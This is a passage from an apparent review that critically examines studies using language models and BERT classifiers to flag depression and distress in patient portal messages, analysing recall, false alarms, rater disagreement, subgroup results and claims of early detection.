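The new negatives, which unlike the old ones all contain a keyword, probably explain most of the change. They also make the high recall less impressive, because a model that flags nearly anything emotional will also catch the subtle positives, including those that two psychiatrists had to discuss.

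The request for reasons may also have contributed. A model that has to justify its answer may look for symptoms to list, and listing them makes a yes more likely. Kim and colleagues changed the messages and the instruction together, so their scores can't show how much each change mattered.

### What 39 messages can settle

The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek R1's F1 runs from 0.67 to 0.97, and for its accuracy from 0.74 to 0.97. The intervals for its recall and false-positive rate are wider. It found 13 of 14 positives, which is compatible with a true recall from 66% to nearly 100%, and it flagged 4 of 25 negatives, which is compatible with a false-positive rate from 5% to 36%.

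All six models were given the same messages, so it is fairer to compare two of them on the messages where they differed. Suppose the runner-up correctly flagged 13 messages and wrongly flagged 10, for an F1 of 0.70. It would have made 11 errors to DeepSeek R1's five. If those 11 included all five of DeepSeek R1's, the models would differ on six messages, all in DeepSeek R1's favour. Two equally good models would split that unevenly about 3% of the time. If they had no errors in common, the split would be 11 to 5, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 21% of the time. DeepSeek R1 is also singled out only because it scored highest of the six, and the top scorer in any group tends to have had some luck.

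The intervals don't account for errors in the labels. If the psychiatrists had labeled one message differently, DeepSeek R1's F1 could have been as low as 0.80 or as high as 0.88.

The test is better evidence about the models as a group. At least three of the six flagged 10 or more of the 25 negatives, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, this result applies to harmless messages that contain an emotional word. Kim and colleagues think such messages may be common in practice, but their test didn't measure how common.

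### Ordinary distress and disorder

The psychiatrists had to distinguish a disorder from several kinds of distress that patients describe in the same words. The example messages below are invented.

A woman writes, "I'm panicking about Thursday's blood test. Can you post the result before the weekend?" She has one worry, and it will probably end when the result arrives. Generalised anxiety disorder, by contrast, involves excessive, hard-to-control worry about several things on most days for at least six months, and it causes marked distress or interferes with daily life. Another patient writes, "Sorry, I've cancelled the blood test again. I don't sleep the night before and then I can't get out of the car." She uses none of the usual words for anxiety, but fear is keeping her from getting care, and a psychiatrist might well want to assess her. The first woman may also be cancelling appointments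 without mentioning it.

Speight, Hermanns and colleagues (2026), in *2026 EASD evidence-based clinical practice guideline for assessing and managing diabetes distress*, define diabetes distress as the emotional burden of living with and managing the disease, which can include worry, guilt, frustration and sadness. They regard it as a natural response, distinct from major depression, and not as a diagnosable mental illness. A pooled analysis of 55 studies that they cite found it in 36% of adults with type 2 diabetes. These patients' messages are likely to contain many of the words that set off false alarms. Many clinicians also report being unsure how diabetes distress differs from depression.

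A flag on such a patient may still be useful. Speight and colleagues say that people with elevated diabetes distress are more likely to develop depression, and want clinicians to ask about the emotional side of diabetes at every consultation. But the help is different, and may be education, psychological support or a simpler treatment plan.

A man writes: "Ever since you told me about my kidneys three weeks ago I've been low and crying most evenings. Should I still take the metformin?" He may be taking in bad news, or he may have adjustment disorder. *Cross-sectional field study comparing hippocampal subfields in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder*, a brain-imaging paper, summarises the definition in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The patient reacts badly to an identifiable stress, usually within a month, can't stop thinking about it and functions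 much worse at work, at home or socially. The symptoms typically pass within six months unless the stress continues, as it does with kidney disease. According to *Clinical utility and psychometric validity of the International Adjustment Disorder Questionnaire*, critics of the diagnosis say it is hard to tell from a normal reaction to stress. Three weeks is also long enough for major depression, if he has enough of the other symptoms. He doesn't say whether he is eating, sleeping or going to work.

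Demoralization is harder still, because specialists disagree about whether it is an illness. Hua and Bhatarasakoon (2024), in *Demoralization*, reviewed 106 articles and settled on six features: general unhappiness and unease, discouragement, helplessness, hopelessness, loss of meaning and purpose, and a sense of failure. Demoralization has a code in ICD-11 but not in the DSM-5. Some of the writers they cite consider it a normal response to overwhelming circumstances, and others consider it a disorder. Clinics have good reason to notice it either way, since the review also cites evidence that it predicts suicidal thoughts better than depression does.

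The usual way to distinguish demoralization from depression is to ask whether patients can still feel pleasure and where they locate the source of their distress. *Depressive Spectrum Disorders in Cancer* summarises a contrast by the psychiatrist John de Figueiredo. Depressed patients locate the source in themselves, feel guilty, and lose both pleasure and motivation. Demoralized patients locate it outside themselves and feel unable to cope. They can still enjoy things and are motivated, but they don't know what to do. For demoralization, *Depression and Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* recommends psychotherapy that restores morale and purpose, in preference to antidepressants.

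Two cases invented by Hua and Bhatarasakoon show how little of this appears in a written message. Ms A, who has breast cancer and is demoralized, asks, "What is the point of going on?" Ms C, who has ovarian cancer and is depressed, wonders why she should try when she doesn't know how long she has left. In a portal message, the two would be nearly impossible to tell apart. A clinician who meets them can learn that Ms A still enjoys time with her family. The clinician can also see that Ms C's face and voice hardly change as she talks about dying, and hear from her husband that even talk of her favourite travels doesn't cheer her up.

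Either woman should get a call, so a flag would be right for both. The distinction matters more when the clinic decides what to offer them, and models are weak at it. *MentalBench* (2026), which tests models on 23 psychiatric disorders, found that they often confused major depression with adjustment disorder, even in unambiguous cases. Several models in *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (2025) often labelled adjustment disorder as depression. Choosing among many diagnoses is harder than answering yes or no, but the Stanford false alarms involved the same confusion.

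### Logical reasons for wrong labels

The two psychiatrists, Rodriguez and van Roessel, also checked the models' explanations for unreasonable arguments and invented facts. They agreed that the reasoning was logical and the explanations thorough, even though the models' labels had often differed from their own.

A model can give a logical explanation for a flag that the psychiatrists wouldn't have raised. For the woman waiting for her blood test, it might write that she reports panic, that anxiety is common in diabetes, and that someone should follow this up. Each step is sensible, but the model has used a lower threshold than the psychiatrists did, and its explanation doesn't show how much worry is too much. Some of the labels may also be debatable. If two psychiatrists find the case for a flag logical, a third might have agreed with it. Kim and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that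 the explanations could help clinicians, but they report only an overall verdict, which doesn't separate the explanations of right answers from those of wrong ones.

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, looked more closely at explanations of this kind. They asked 321 people to rate the distress in 1,198 Reddit posts as none, mild, or moderate and above, and then gave the posts to language models. The open-weight models agreed with the raters on only 31% to 44% of the posts rated none to mild, and most of their errors were overestimates. In explanations from two of these models, the researchers found emotive phrases matched directly to a severity level, regardless of the rest of the post. They also found claims that the writer's daily life had suffered when nothing in the post suggested it.

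Some newer and larger models also overrated the milder posts, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Making GPT-5 reason for longer did not help. Claude Opus 4, from the same year, did not tend to overrate them. The readers were laypeople, and the researchers had picked most of the posts for their emotional content, which may have exaggerated the effect. When they told the models which community a post came from and added examples, overestimates fell and underestimates rose, much as examples had made the Stanford models stricter.

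A model can also note the right symptoms and still miss the condition, as GPT-4.1 Mini did in interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied. For anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress, its explanations mentioned more symptoms in the cases it missed than in those it found. A reviewer who checked only whether the model had noticed the symptoms would have approved those answers. The psychiatrist's review in the Korean cancer study shows such errors more clearly.

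An explanation can still save time for the nurse who receives a flag by pointing to the sentence that prompted it. She then has to read that sentence in context and decide for herself, because a well-argued explanation is little evidence that the flag is right.

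## Cancer patients' messages, labelled by seven clinicians who often disagreed

The diabetes study excluded messages its two readers disagreed on from its main test, but an earlier Stanford project, *Applying natural language processing to patient messages to identify depression concerns* (Van Buchem, de Hond and colleagues, 2024), kept such messages. The team collected messages that cancer patients had sent to their care teams, asked health professionals to mark the ones that raised a concern about depression, and trained four programs to reproduce the labels. The program with the highest recall found about three quarters of the messages marked as concerning, and two thirds of its flags were false alarms.

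Two of the four models are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and none of the four is a chatbot. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) gives BERT's size as 110 million parameters, about a seventieth the size of the smaller Llama model in the diabetes test. BERT reads text but doesn't write replies, and it can't follow an instruction to answer yes or no. Researchers have to fine-tune it, adjusting its parameters on thousands of labelled examples until its answers match the labels.

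### Half at random, half by alarm words

The messages came from patients who visited the Stanford Cancer Center between 2009 and 2022. The team used only English messages in threads that patients had started, and chose half of the sample at random. For the other half, a social worker and a data scientist listed words that signalled alarm and words that signalled concern. The team included every message with an alarm word, then filled the remaining places with randomly chosen messages that contained a concern word.

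Clinicians then labelled each message on its content, regardless of whether it contained a listed word. A simple word search, which would have scored perfectly on the diabetes set, would therefore do badly here. Only 90 of the 907 test messages were positive, but at least 450 or so should contain a listed word. A search that flagged every message with a listed word could reach a precision of at most 20% and an F1 of about 0.33, and all four trained programs did better.

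The lists included words for anxiety because the team wanted the programs to learn to tell anxious messages from depressed ones. A message that showed only anxiety therefore counted as negative for depression. The psychiatrist in the diabetes study might have marked some of this study's false alarms as positive.

Oncologists, data scientists, medical students and a social worker together defined "concerning for depression". Seven health professionals then labelled 6,600 messages from 3,312 patients. The paper says they varied in clinical experience, age, gender, race and ethnicity, but does not describe any of them as a psychiatrist. All seven read the same 100 messages, and the majority decided the label. The other 6,500 apparently had one reader each.

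### Four programs, 90 concerning messages

The two simplest programs, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), use the words in a message but ignore their order, and give more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection. The two BERT models take each word's context into account. The team gave one of them, RedditBERT, extra training on a million posts from r/Depression, a large Reddit forum, to expose it to the everyday language people use to describe depression. The team then fine-tuned both BERT models on the labelled patient messages outside the test set.

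The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Concerning messages found (of 90) | False alarms (of 817) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 46 | ~98 |
| SVM | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 54 | ~96 |
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.48 | ~61 | ~104 |
| RedditBERT | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 67 | 133 |

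The paper's abstract swaps the AUROCs of BERT and RedditBERT, but the figures here match its results text and tables. The models' 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.82–0.90 and 0.85–0.91), and van Buchem and colleagues found no significant difference between them. RedditBERT found about six more concerning messages than BERT and raised about 29 more false alarms, so the extra training seems mostly to have made it more likely to flag messages.

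All four scores may be slightly too high. Patients averaged two messages each in the whole collection but only 1.2 in the test set, which suggests that the team split the data by message rather than by patient. If so, some patients had messages in both the training and test data, and a model can score slightly higher when it has already seen a patient's writing or medical history.

### Why a good AUROC leaves two false alarms in three

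Each program gives a message a score, and the clinic flags every message whose score reaches a cutoff. A lower cutoff finds more of the concerning messages but raises more false alarms. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every cutoff produces the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

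RedditBERT's AUROC of 0.88 means that a concerning message outscored, on average, 88% of the 817 negative messages. This is a good ranking, but an average of about 98 negative messages still ranked above each concerning one.

At the cutoff the team used, RedditBERT flagged 200 messages, 67 correctly and 133 wrongly, and missed 23. Its recall was 74% and its false-positive rate was 16%, but false alarms outnumbered correct flags two to one because the test had 817 negatives and only 90 positives. With 90 negatives, the same false-positive rate would have produced about 15 false alarms and a precision of 82%. The AUROC would have stayed at 0.88, because it measures how well the model ranks positives above negatives, regardless of how many there are of each.

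The share of positive messages also accounts for much of the gap in F1 between this study and the diabetes one. At the same recall and false-positive rate, RedditBERT would have an F1 of about 0.78 instead of 0.46 on a set with as many positives as negatives, like the diabetes set. The best diabetes model reached 0.93. Positives would be scarcer in an ordinary inbox than the 10% here, since the team chose half of these messages for the words they contained.

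For each program, the cancer team used the cutoff that gave the highest F1. A clinic more worried about missing patients could choose a lower cutoff. This was not possible with the diabetes models, which gave only yes-or-no answers.

### What the readers' disagreement does to a score

To measure how well the seven readers agreed, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree if they handed out the same labels at random:

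alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The clinicians' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Van Buchem and colleagues call this moderate and note that people who label tweets for mental health symptoms agree about as well. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying only on data with an alpha above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

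The team also recalculated alpha leaving out one reader at a time, and got values from 0.32 to 0.52. The jump to 0.52 means that one reader labelled the messages quite differently from the others. If the seven shared the work equally, that person labelled about 900 of the messages used to train or test the programs.

Suppose two clinicians each mark 10 messages in 100 as concerning, about the share in the test set. If they marked messages at random, they would disagree on 18 of the 100 (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An alpha of 0.38 means they would disagree 62% as often, on about 11 messages. They would agree on the other 89, but nearly all of those are messages that neither marked. Both would mark only about 4.4 messages, so when one clinician marked a message, the other would have marked it too only about 44% of the time.

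By this rough estimate, a clinician judged against a colleague's labels would have had precision, recall and F1 of about 0.44, compared with 0.48 for BERT and 0.46 for RedditBERT. This suggests that the models matched a clinician's labels about as well as another clinician would have. The estimate is based on only 100 messages, and it would rise to 0.50 if 20% of them were positive. It would be 0.57 for the six clinicians who agreed most.

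A model can beat an individual clinician because it learns from all seven, which cancels out some of their quirks, but it still can't predict which of them will label a particular message. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 774 would worry no reader, and each reader would mark 44% of the other 226 in no predictable pattern. These numbers reproduce the 10% positive rate and the alpha of 0.38. The best possible model would flag all 226 messages, catching the roughly 100 that the assigned reader had marked and raising 126 false alarms. Its precision would be 0.44, its F1 0.61 and its AUROC 0.93.

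Alternatively, all seven clinicians might mark the same 40 or so clear messages in every 1,000, with all their other marks being random slips. The best possible F1 would then be 0.58. Real disagreement probably lies between these two patterns, so no model could be expected to score much above 0.6 against these labels, however well it understood the patients. Some of RedditBERT's 133 false alarms are therefore almost certainly messages that another of the seven would have marked.

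Adding two more readers for each test message would have taken about 1,800 extra readings and given the team a more reliable reference standard. Van Buchem and colleagues defend their choice by saying that health professionals do read such messages differently. That fairly describes a clinic, but the disagreement makes the scores a poor guide to how many distressed patients a model would miss.

### Would better tuning have helped?

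Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for identifying depression concerns in cancer patients*, replied in the same journal that the BERT models may not have performed as well as they could. They suggest trying other members of the BERT family and tuning the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training. The original paper gives this some support, because it describes a systematic search for the best settings of the two simpler programs but not of the BERT models. If the BERT models were under-tuned, the study understated their lead over the simpler programs.

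Outsiders can't retrain the models on these messages because they are confidential. Evidence from other texts suggests that using a different model would bring modest gains. *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (2024) compares six BERT-family models on a dataset labelled for the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9. Averaged over the symptoms, standard BERT had an F1 of 0.68 and RoBERTa-Large, the best of the six, had 0.72. RoBERTa-Large was clearly better than BERT on sleep problems (0.75 against 0.66) and slightly worse on low mood (0.86 against 0.88). DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, averaged 0.69, so size alone made little difference.

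Fine-tuning a much larger model might achieve more. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a 2026 review, found that most studies describe fine-tuning as crucial. In one, GPT-4 without fine-tuning did no better at recognising depression in interviews than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older model. The review mentions the cancer study as a case in which fine-tuning did not always help. But the cancer team fine-tuned both of its BERT models, and it was the extra training on Reddit posts that made no significant difference. Disagreement among the clinicians would still limit any model's F1 on these messages to about 0.6.

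### Many flagged patients were already diagnosed

Van Buchem and colleagues also compared the flags with patients' later care. Patients who sent a message that RedditBERT flagged were more likely than others to receive a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental health referral within the next 3, 6 and 12 months. The seven readers had no part in those decisions, which suggests that the flags detect some real signs of depression.

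The study doesn't show that the flags would have found patients sooner, because flagged patients were also more likely to have had a diagnosis, a prescription or a referral before they wrote. The team deliberately kept such patients in, because earlier depression is the strongest known predictor of later depression, and 34% of the 3,312 patients had a diagnosis on record. A hypothetical patient who writes, "I'm nearly out of my Zoloft, can you renew it?" might well be flagged and then get a prescription, but the flag would have added no new information.

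The models' explanations give this worry some support. The team used LIME, a method that marks the words that pushed a model towards or away from a flag, and asked the seven readers to compare the results for the two BERT models. They preferred BERT's explanation for 14 of 26 messages, which shows no clear preference. One reader was pleased that RedditBERT used the names of prescription drugs. Another couldn't see why "testosterone" had counted as a sign that a message was not concerning.

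A fairer test of early detection would follow only patients with no earlier diagnosis or treatment. Van Buchem and colleagues accept that their model may be better at recognising depression than at predicting it. When the same group added the model's output to a separate program for predicting depression, the predictions did not improve.

### Sixteen Black patients

The team compared the two BERT models across groups of patients. The numbers of patients are those in the test set.

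| | Patients | BERT: AUROC | BERT: recall | RedditBERT: AUROC | RedditBERT: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 476 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Men | 284 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| White | 519 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Asian | 136 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Black | 16 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 44 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 709 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

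The recall of 0.33 for Black patients is based on only 16 patients, and most likely means that each model found one of three concerning messages. That result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 1% to 91%, so the study can't show whether the models perform poorly for Black patients.

Van Buchem and colleagues conclude that RedditBERT performed more evenly across groups than BERT, which holds for sex and ethnicity but not for race. RedditBERT's recall was 16 points lower for Asian than for White patients, while BERT's was 8 points higher for Asian patients, though the confidence intervals are wide. Yet RedditBERT's AUROC was 0.91 for Asian patients, its highest among these groups. It ranked their messages well but probably gave them lower scores, so fewer of the concerning ones reached the cutoff. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, a clinic that checks a model for fairness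 also needs to look at recall in each group.

The team attributes the weak results for Black patients to the small number of Black patients and recommends training on more diverse data. Evidence from social media suggests that this may not be enough. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, reproduces results from Rai and colleagues, who trained models on the language of Black and of White people and compared the predictions with the severity of their depression. When a model was trained on White people's language, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with severity in White people and 0.13 in Black people. Training on Black people's language left the correlation for Black people at 0.13. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a 2026 study of stories that people tell about their own lives, cites a similar finding that frequent use of "I"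 was associated with depression in White people but not in Black people.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that these were public Facebook posts. Given the prejudice they face, Black people may have particular reason to keep signs of mental illness out of public view and to talk about it in private. Portal messages to a care team are much more private, so models might do better on them, but sixteen patients are too few to tell.

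The labels may also be less accurate for some ethnic groups. *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, a 2026 analysis of participants in the UK Biobank health study, combined questionnaires, self-reports and medical records and identified a history of depression in 24.1% of White participants and 15.1% of Black participants. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the odds for Black participants were 0.40 times those for White participants. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how common depression is. But if missed cases explain part of it, a model scored against diagnoses in the medical record would be marked wrong for flagging Black patients whose depression nobody had recorded.

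## Heart patients' messages over several years, scored against the charted diagnosis

Many of the cancer patients whose messages a program flagged already had a depression diagnosis, so the flags didn't help the clinic detect it earlier. A Stanford team then studied how much earlier a model could have detected depression in patients who had not yet been diagnosed. *Leveraging Large Language Models and Patient Portal Messages for Early Identification*, a preprint from August 2025, covers people with cardiovascular disease. Its main result is that a small, freely downloadable model detected depression on average 660 days before the diagnosis appeared in the patient's chart.

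Jiyeong Kim led both this study and the diabetes study, in which a psychiatrist confirmed the label on each message. This study gave the models years of each patient's messages and checked their answers against the diagnosis in the medical record.

This work still seems to be a preprint. Stanford's profile page *Jiyeong Kim* lists the journal version of the diabetes study, but its newest entries, from 2025, include no journal version of this one. A fuller account may follow, since Kim's grant for this line of research, described in NIH's *Leveraging Large Language Models and Machine Learning Algorithms to Assess Depression* (2024), runs until July 2028.

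### Who could enter the test

The team found 115,156 people with cardiovascular disease in Stanford's records, 26,578 of whom (23.1%) also had depression. The team kept the 2,314 who were diagnosed with cardiovascular disease between 2014 and 2024, were later diagnosed with depression, and sent at least one message between the two diagnoses. Three quarters of them were 65 or older, and about two thirds were White.

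Those 2,314 people make up only 8.7% of the heart patients with depression. Some of the others presumably had depression first, and some never sent a message.

The rule about messages also favours patients whose depression diagnosis came late, because they had more time to write. A patient diagnosed with depression three weeks after a heart attack had only those three weeks. Early depression is common in these patients, affecting about one person in five soon after a heart attack by Kumar and Banerjee's estimate. In the Stanford cohort the typical gap between the heart and depression diagnoses was 1,746 days, nearly five years, which left a lot of time to flag depression before it was diagnosed.

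The team calls the study prospective, probably because the models judged messages as if the patients had not yet been diagnosed. By the usual definition it is retrospective, since the patients already had their diagnoses when the models read the messages. Only two of the 29 studies of screening and diagnosis in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a 2026 review, were prospective.

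### What the two models scored

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, which was the smaller Llama in the diabetes study, and MedGemma 4B, a Google DeepMind model for medical text. These versions date from July 2024 and July 2025, so newer models may do better.

Llama's sensitivity was 83.6% (95% confidence interval 81.1 to 85.9) and its positive predictive value was 51.2% (47.5 to 54.5). MedGemma's sensitivity was 71.0% (67.0 to 75.3). The abstract gives no positive predictive value for MedGemma, so the model's lower sensitivity could mean that it is worse at telling patients with a charted diagnosis from those without, or only that its threshold for flagging is higher.

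The published intervals are wider than they would be if each score were the share of the 2,314 patients that the model found. Llama's interval would then run from about 82.1 to 85.1. Its published interval is about as wide as 900 cases would produce, and MedGemma's is about as wide as 460 would produce. The team may have scored only part of the cohort, or counted something other than patients.

### One flag from many messages

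A clinic that follows patients over time needs a rule for combining the model's answers on many messages into one answer per patient. The simplest is to flag a patient as soon as any message gets a yes. The choice of rule matters a great deal because, under this one, each additional message is another chance for a false alarm. The abstract doesn't state which rule the study used.

If a model wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, and a patient who is never depressed sends *n* of them, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This assumes the errors are independent.

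| False-positive rate per message | 7 messages | 20 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 52% | 88% | 99% |

These rates are realistic for Llama 3.1 8B. In Kim and colleagues' diabetes test, the model wrongly flagged about 1% of the negative messages with examples in the prompt and about 9% or more without them.

The message counts are also realistic. Patients at Mass General Brigham who sent any messages averaged about ten in a year, which would come to about 50 over 1,746 days. A later Stanford study of people with diabetes who went on to have a stroke found an average of only 6.5 messages per patient. False flags probably cluster in patients who often write in an anxious or weary tone, so the true figures would be lower than those in the table.

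If the clinic waits for two flagged messages, the chance of a false flag falls from 39% to 9% for a patient who sends 50 harmless messages to a model with a 1% error rate. But the clinic would then miss a depressed patient who mentions their symptoms only once.

Pooling messages also raises sensitivity, even for a program that flags messages at random. If every patient sends 50 messages and the program flags 3.6% of all messages, about 84% of patients will get at least one flag, which matches Llama's patient-level sensitivity of 83.6%. That figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many messages each person sent and how often the model flagged people who never became depressed.

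### A false positive where everyone became a case

Everyone in the cohort eventually received a depression diagnosis. If flags are scored per patient against that later diagnosis, none can be wrong, so any program, including the random one, would have a positive predictive value of 100%. The team reports 51.2%, so it must have counted some flags as false, but the abstract doesn't specify which ones.

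The abstract doesn't mention heart patients without depression, but the team may have tested the models on some. If so, the predictive value depends on how many the team included. With equal numbers of patients with and without depression, flagging everyone would give a predictive value of 50%, which lies inside Llama's confidence interval.

Alternatively, a flag may have counted as correct only if the diagnosis followed within a set time. A flag raised three years before the diagnosis could then count as a false positive. That rule would be strict and sensible, but it would be hard to reconcile with an average lead of 660 days unless the time allowed was very long.

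Or the team may have judged each flagged message by its text, counting a flag as false if the message showed no sign of depression. The 51.2% would then be a message-level score, like those from the diabetes and cancer studies, and nearly half of the flagged messages would show no sign of depression. Any lead time measured from one of these false flags would be meaningless.

These readings have very different consequences for a clinic, so the predictive value can't be carried over to practice until the definition is known.

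### What 660 days could mean

This test covers patients like the man with the water pill, who told his clinic that he no longer saw the point of his rehab classes. A model might flag his message 660 days before a doctor records depression in his chart.

The patient may have been depressed the whole time without anyone asking him about it. He may instead have been low for a month, recovered when the clinic lowered his dose, and become depressed nearly two years later after his wife died. Or he may only have been tired, in which case the model misread his message and the later depression was unrelated to it. The study would credit the model with detecting depression 660 days early in all three cases, but only in the first would an earlier call have caught the depression that the doctor eventually recorded.

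The first explanation is plausible because a diagnosis is nearly always charted late, only after the patient has mentioned the problem or a clinician has asked about it. According to the NIH grant summary, symptoms of depression may not come up in heart clinics, where clinicians concentrate on the physical illness. Kumar and Banerjee add that some of those clinicians feel uncomfortable dealing with patients' mental health or don't consider it their responsibility. A model that read messages perfectly would therefore often flag a problem before it was charted.

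A diagnosis may also be charted well after the clinic or another doctor knows about it. A heart patient might write, "My psychiatrist across town has put me on sertraline, is that safe with my other pills?" If Stanford's record had no code for depression until a year later, flagging that message would count as detecting depression a year early, even though the patient was already being treated for it.

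Chance alone could produce an average lead longer than 660 days. A program that picked one random moment in each patient's 1,746 days would land, on average, 873 days before the diagnosis. The program that flags 3.6% of messages at random would have an even longer average lead, because lead time is counted from the first flag. With 50 evenly spaced messages per patient, its first flag would come about 1,120 days before the diagnosis, averaged over the patients it flagged. The lead is almost the same with seven messages per patient and a flag rate of 23%, which also flags about 84% of patients.

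A program that flagged messages at random, without reading them, could match Llama's sensitivity and have a lead time more than a year longer. A long lead time is therefore poor evidence of early detection when follow-up is long and a single flag counts as a detection. Llama's shorter lead time is, if anything, a mildly good sign, since a model that responds to real symptoms should raise more flags as the diagnosis approaches. But patients may also write more often as they get sicker or as portals become more popular, and that alone would move random flags closer to the diagnosis.

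### The comparison that would tell them apart

The most useful addition would be heart patients who never received a depression diagnosis, matched to diagnosed patients on age, sex, length of follow-up and number of messages. Each would be assigned the date of their matched partner's diagnosis, and the same model would read their messages up to that date under the same rule. If it flagged 80% of them, with a similar lead time before that date, the result would mostly reflect chance or a very low threshold. If it flagged 20%, the flags would clearly help identify who becomes depressed.

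The team could also compare how often the model flags messages in the last 90 days before the diagnosis with how often it did three years earlier. A rise in the depressed group but not in the matched group would suggest that the model detects the illness as it develops. If the rate was high throughout, the model might be responding to a gloomy writing style or a chronic illness.

Neither comparison can distinguish missed depression from a passing low mood, because people who recover from a low spell may still be more likely to become depressed later. Telling the two apart requires assessing the patient's condition at the time of the flag. A psychiatrist could read the notes and messages from those weeks without knowing what happened later. Better still, a clinic could run the model live and interview flagged and unflagged patients within days.

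*Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events* (Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues, 2023) compared 420 Mayo Clinic portal messages sent within 30 days before a suicide-related event with 420 randomly chosen messages that were not.

In *Patient-Centered, Graph-Augmented Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Passive Surveillance for Early Stroke Risk Detection*, Kim, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in messages from 4,465 people with diabetes who later had a stroke and 1,947 controls who had not. They then simulated screening over fixed windows of 3 to 90 days. Sensitivity rose from 35% to 42% over 14 days to 63% to 72% over 90 days. Alert burden, the share of patients who would get at least one alert, ranged from 16% to 35%.

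The stroke results show that a comparison group is not enough if it differs too much from the cases. Specificity was 100% in every window, which is surprising because the system's high-risk signs include muscle stiffness, dizziness and questions about vaccines. But 99.5% of the controls were 65 or older, against 83.8% of the stroke patients, so the matching on age was loose. With no false alerts, an alert burden of 35% and a sensitivity of 72% mean that about half of the people in the simulation went on to have a stroke, far more than in any clinic. Kim and colleagues adjusted the predictive value for a realistic number of strokes, but this changes nothing when the false-positive rate is zero. The adjustment would make a large difference if the true false-positive rate were even 1%.

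### Is 51% as good as the PHQ-9?

The team describes Llama's predictive value as comparable with that of the PHQ-9. But predictive value, unlike sensitivity and specificity, depends on how common the condition is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Köse and colleagues cite 85% for both the sensitivity and the specificity of the PHQ-9. Both figures fall within the ranges Kumar and Banerjee give for primary care and other medical settings, which are 83% to 87% for sensitivity and 78% to 92% for specificity. In coronary patients, Kumar and Banerjee report 76% for both, at a much lower cutoff of 6.

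If its sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, the PHQ-9 has a predictive value of 30% in a population where 7% are depressed, as in the general population, and 60% among heart patients if 20.8% are. With the coronary figures, the value for heart patients drops to 45%. With 85% for both, the PHQ-9 would have a predictive value of 51% if about 16% of the people who filled it in were depressed.

The same arithmetic shows what Llama's scores would mean if the false positives came from an added group of patients without depression. The middle column gives the specificity Llama must have had to reach 51.2% with a sensitivity of 83.6%.

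| Share with depression in the test | Llama's specificity | PHQ-9's predictive value in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 39% |
| 20.8% | 79% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 85% |

In the first row, Llama would be clearly better than the PHQ-9 questionnaire. In the second it would be somewhat worse, and in the third it would be almost useless, because it would flag four out of five people who are well. The predictive value is 51.2% in every row, so the fact that Llama matches the PHQ-9 on that measure can't show which row is closest to the truth.

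The comparison also mixes two time scales. Someone who scores 10 on the PHQ-9 counts as a true positive only if an interview at about the same time finds depression. If a flag from Llama counts as correct whenever a diagnosis follows, that diagnosis can come years later. More people become depressed over five years than are depressed in any given fortnight, so the longer window makes a flag more likely to be correct by chance.

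However, scoring against the chart may understate Llama's performance. If the test included patients without a charted diagnosis, some of them were probably depressed, and flagging them would count as a false positive. Those flags would have counted as correct if the patients had been interviewed, so the true predictive value could be higher than 51%. Codes that a doctor entered without much evidence would have the opposite effect.

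A clinic could also send the questionnaire through the portal. I.M. Matters (2022), a publication of the American College of Physicians, describes a trial of this approach in one clinic. In the group that received the online form, 8% screened positive for moderate to severe depression, compared with 3% under usual care. That clinic's patients used the portal a great deal, so other clinics may see a smaller gain. But a questionnaire can reach patients who never write about their mood, including portal users who would have been excluded from the Stanford cohort because they sent no messages. To compare the two methods fairly, a heart clinic would have to send the PHQ-9 to the same patients whose messages the model screens, then interview a sample of them regardless of either method's results.

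## Cancer interviews in Korea, rated item by item

In a South Korean study of cancer patients, psychiatrists rated each patient's symptoms during an interview, and another review resolved the cases where a language model disagreed with the psychiatrists. By contrast, nobody examined the heart patients when they wrote their messages, so it is hard to tell which of Llama's flags were mistakes.

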